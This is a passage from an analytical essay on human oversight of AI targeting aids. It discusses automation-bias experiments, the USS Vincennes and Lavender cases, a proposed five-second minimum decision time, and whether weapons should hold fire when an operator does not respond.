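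Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to have made people more willing to follow its advice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Some of these changes corrected mistakes, so the rates don't measure how often the advice misled people.

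*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from 236 West Point cadets who did the same task in 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The table's error rates cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
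|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public group to follow wrong advice, even after the researchers allowed for the cadets' better practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, though they can't show that it caused the difference. The public group took the test three years earlier and scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so its members had some reason to defer to an adviser.

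The last row, which the researchers count as algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. The number of rounds in it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That makes sense if the testing covered the current conditions, but an operator who hears that a classifier did well in summer might trust it too much in snow.

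In both experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Operators who see the software's answer first may find it harder to form an independent view. A long run of correct answers may also make them less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Results from other fields are mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The effect was weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, which suggests that some participants in other studies had little reason to check. Time pressure seems to make automation bias worse. Gupta's opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026)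 cites a Wharton business school study in which people followed wrong AI advice about three-quarters of the time. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of their doing so.

### Showing people the score

Participants in the aircraft experiments were told how well tested their adviser was, but didn't see a confidence score for each answer. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter came closer to testing such scores in 2006. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with software that helped them detect ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the software's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

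In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with the help of an AI. Showing the AI's confidence led people to rely on it more when it was more likely to be right, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge that lets them correct the AI's errors. An operator who sees only the munition's picture and confidence score would have little such knowledge.

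These benefits also depend on the score being well calibrated. Jingshu Li and colleagues found in 2024 that people made worse decisions when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, and had difficulty noticing the miscalibration. Telling them about it helped them notice, but they then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions didn't improve. For the munition's operator, a warning that nobody has tested the software on snow-covered roads may be more useful than a precise score of 0.87, but the operator would still need another way to identify the vehicle.

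### The USS Vincennes

Operators can also misread correct data. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The US Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The airliner had been climbing and sending a transponder code that civilian aircraft use. But one operator reported a military code that the crew associated with F-14s, possibly because his equipment was still picking up signals from the airport. Others reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The large screens didn't show its height, so operators had to compare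 readings from a smaller display over time.

The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Once some of the crew expected an attack, they seem to have interpreted new information to fit that expectation. The inquiry noted that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his ship's system.

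Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The inquiry supports the narrower claim that Aegis measured the aircraft's height and received its code correctly, but the crew decided what kind of aircraft it was. A display that plainly showed "climbing" might have helped more than another confidence score.

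### Lavender

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender rated nearly every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects.

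The officers said the army changed the rating threshold for marking someone as a suspect, which changed the number of suspects. A broader definition of a militant also brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The army approved wide use of the lists after checking several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. But the check couldn't show that the rate stayed the same after the threshold or definition changed, and a looser standard would probably let in more errors.

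One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a male civilian.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and military directives.

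Based on a later Washington Post report, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the results instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Outsiders can't settle this without records of the reviews, but a commander's choice of confidence threshold matters either way.

### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, proposed a law requiring that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive this requirement when necessary for a mission, provided they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

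ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding clearly improves with more time, up to about seven seconds. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of how long drivers in automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. Noticing where other cars are seems easier than deciding whether a vehicle carries rockets or pipes, so five seconds may be too short for the munition's operator.

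ARI calls five seconds a bare minimum and says that operators also need training, well-designed displays and commanders who encourage them to question the software. It also says that operators can't properly assess and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, so its five-second minimum seems low. The Vincennes captain and the officer who described 20-second reviews both had more than five seconds.

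The exemption makes sense for a gun defending a ship from a missile, where a five-second wait could be fatal. But ARI's main examples are the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and Patriot, as a defensive system, would probably be exempt. The law would matter more for weapons like the invented munition, which could usually circle for longer than five seconds. If the munition had no radio link, its crew would need a waiver, so someone would at least have to justify sending it without an operator.

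"The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain", published in *War on the Rocks*, argues that current human oversight can't keep up with targeting at machine speed, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgements must remain human. Such an agreement would address what the operator decides as well as how long the decision takes.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from his own mistake. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger and a ricochet wounded another.

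Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented this. But he opposes letting machines make the decision in close ground combat, because soldiers have to infer intent from context and a computer only matches patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or high altitude.

His experience is stronger evidence for giving people better information than for trusting their judgement. He had training, good communications and several sources that agreed, and he was still wrong. But he did something software can't do when he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. The munition's search falls between his two settings, because it looks for large vehicles rather than people, but on roads full of civilian lorries.

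### If nobody answers

An operator may be busy, or the link may fail, so designers have to decide what the system does when it gets no reply. ARI distinguishes a human "in the loop", where the system holds fire until somebody approves, from a human "on the loop", where it fires unless somebody stops it. A minimum decision time doesn't determine which default applies, because a weapon could wait five seconds for approval or five seconds for a veto.

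Suppose the munitions refer 100 vehicles to the operator, 60 launchers and 40 lorries, and the link fails at random for 20 of them. If the munitions hold fire when they get no reply, they fail to attack about 12 launchers. If they fire, they wrongly attack about eight lorries. If attacking a lorry is four times as bad as failing to attack a launcher, firing without a reply does nearly three times as much harm as holding fire.

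A veto also puts more pressure on the operator, who must notice the error and act before time runs out. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. Under a veto, a doubtful attack goes ahead unless the operator acts, so an unsure operator may find it easier to do nothing.

If the weapon holds fire when the operator doesn't reply, an enemy can protect its launchers by jamming the link, just as it can exploit other hold-fire conditions. If the weapon fires instead, jamming removes the only person who could have stopped it from hitting a lorry. Holding is the more sensible default for referred vehicles, because the software couldn't classify them reliably.

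When a missile is seconds away, a ship's defences may need to fire even if the operator hasn't responded. But the Vincennes crew mistakenly believed they were under attack when they shot down Flight 655, so the navy should make this default depend on measured speed and course rather than on a label such as "hostile". Flight 655 was climbing at under 400 knots, far slower than a supersonic missile. Speed alone wouldn't be enough, though, because some anti-ship missiles fly little faster than an airliner.
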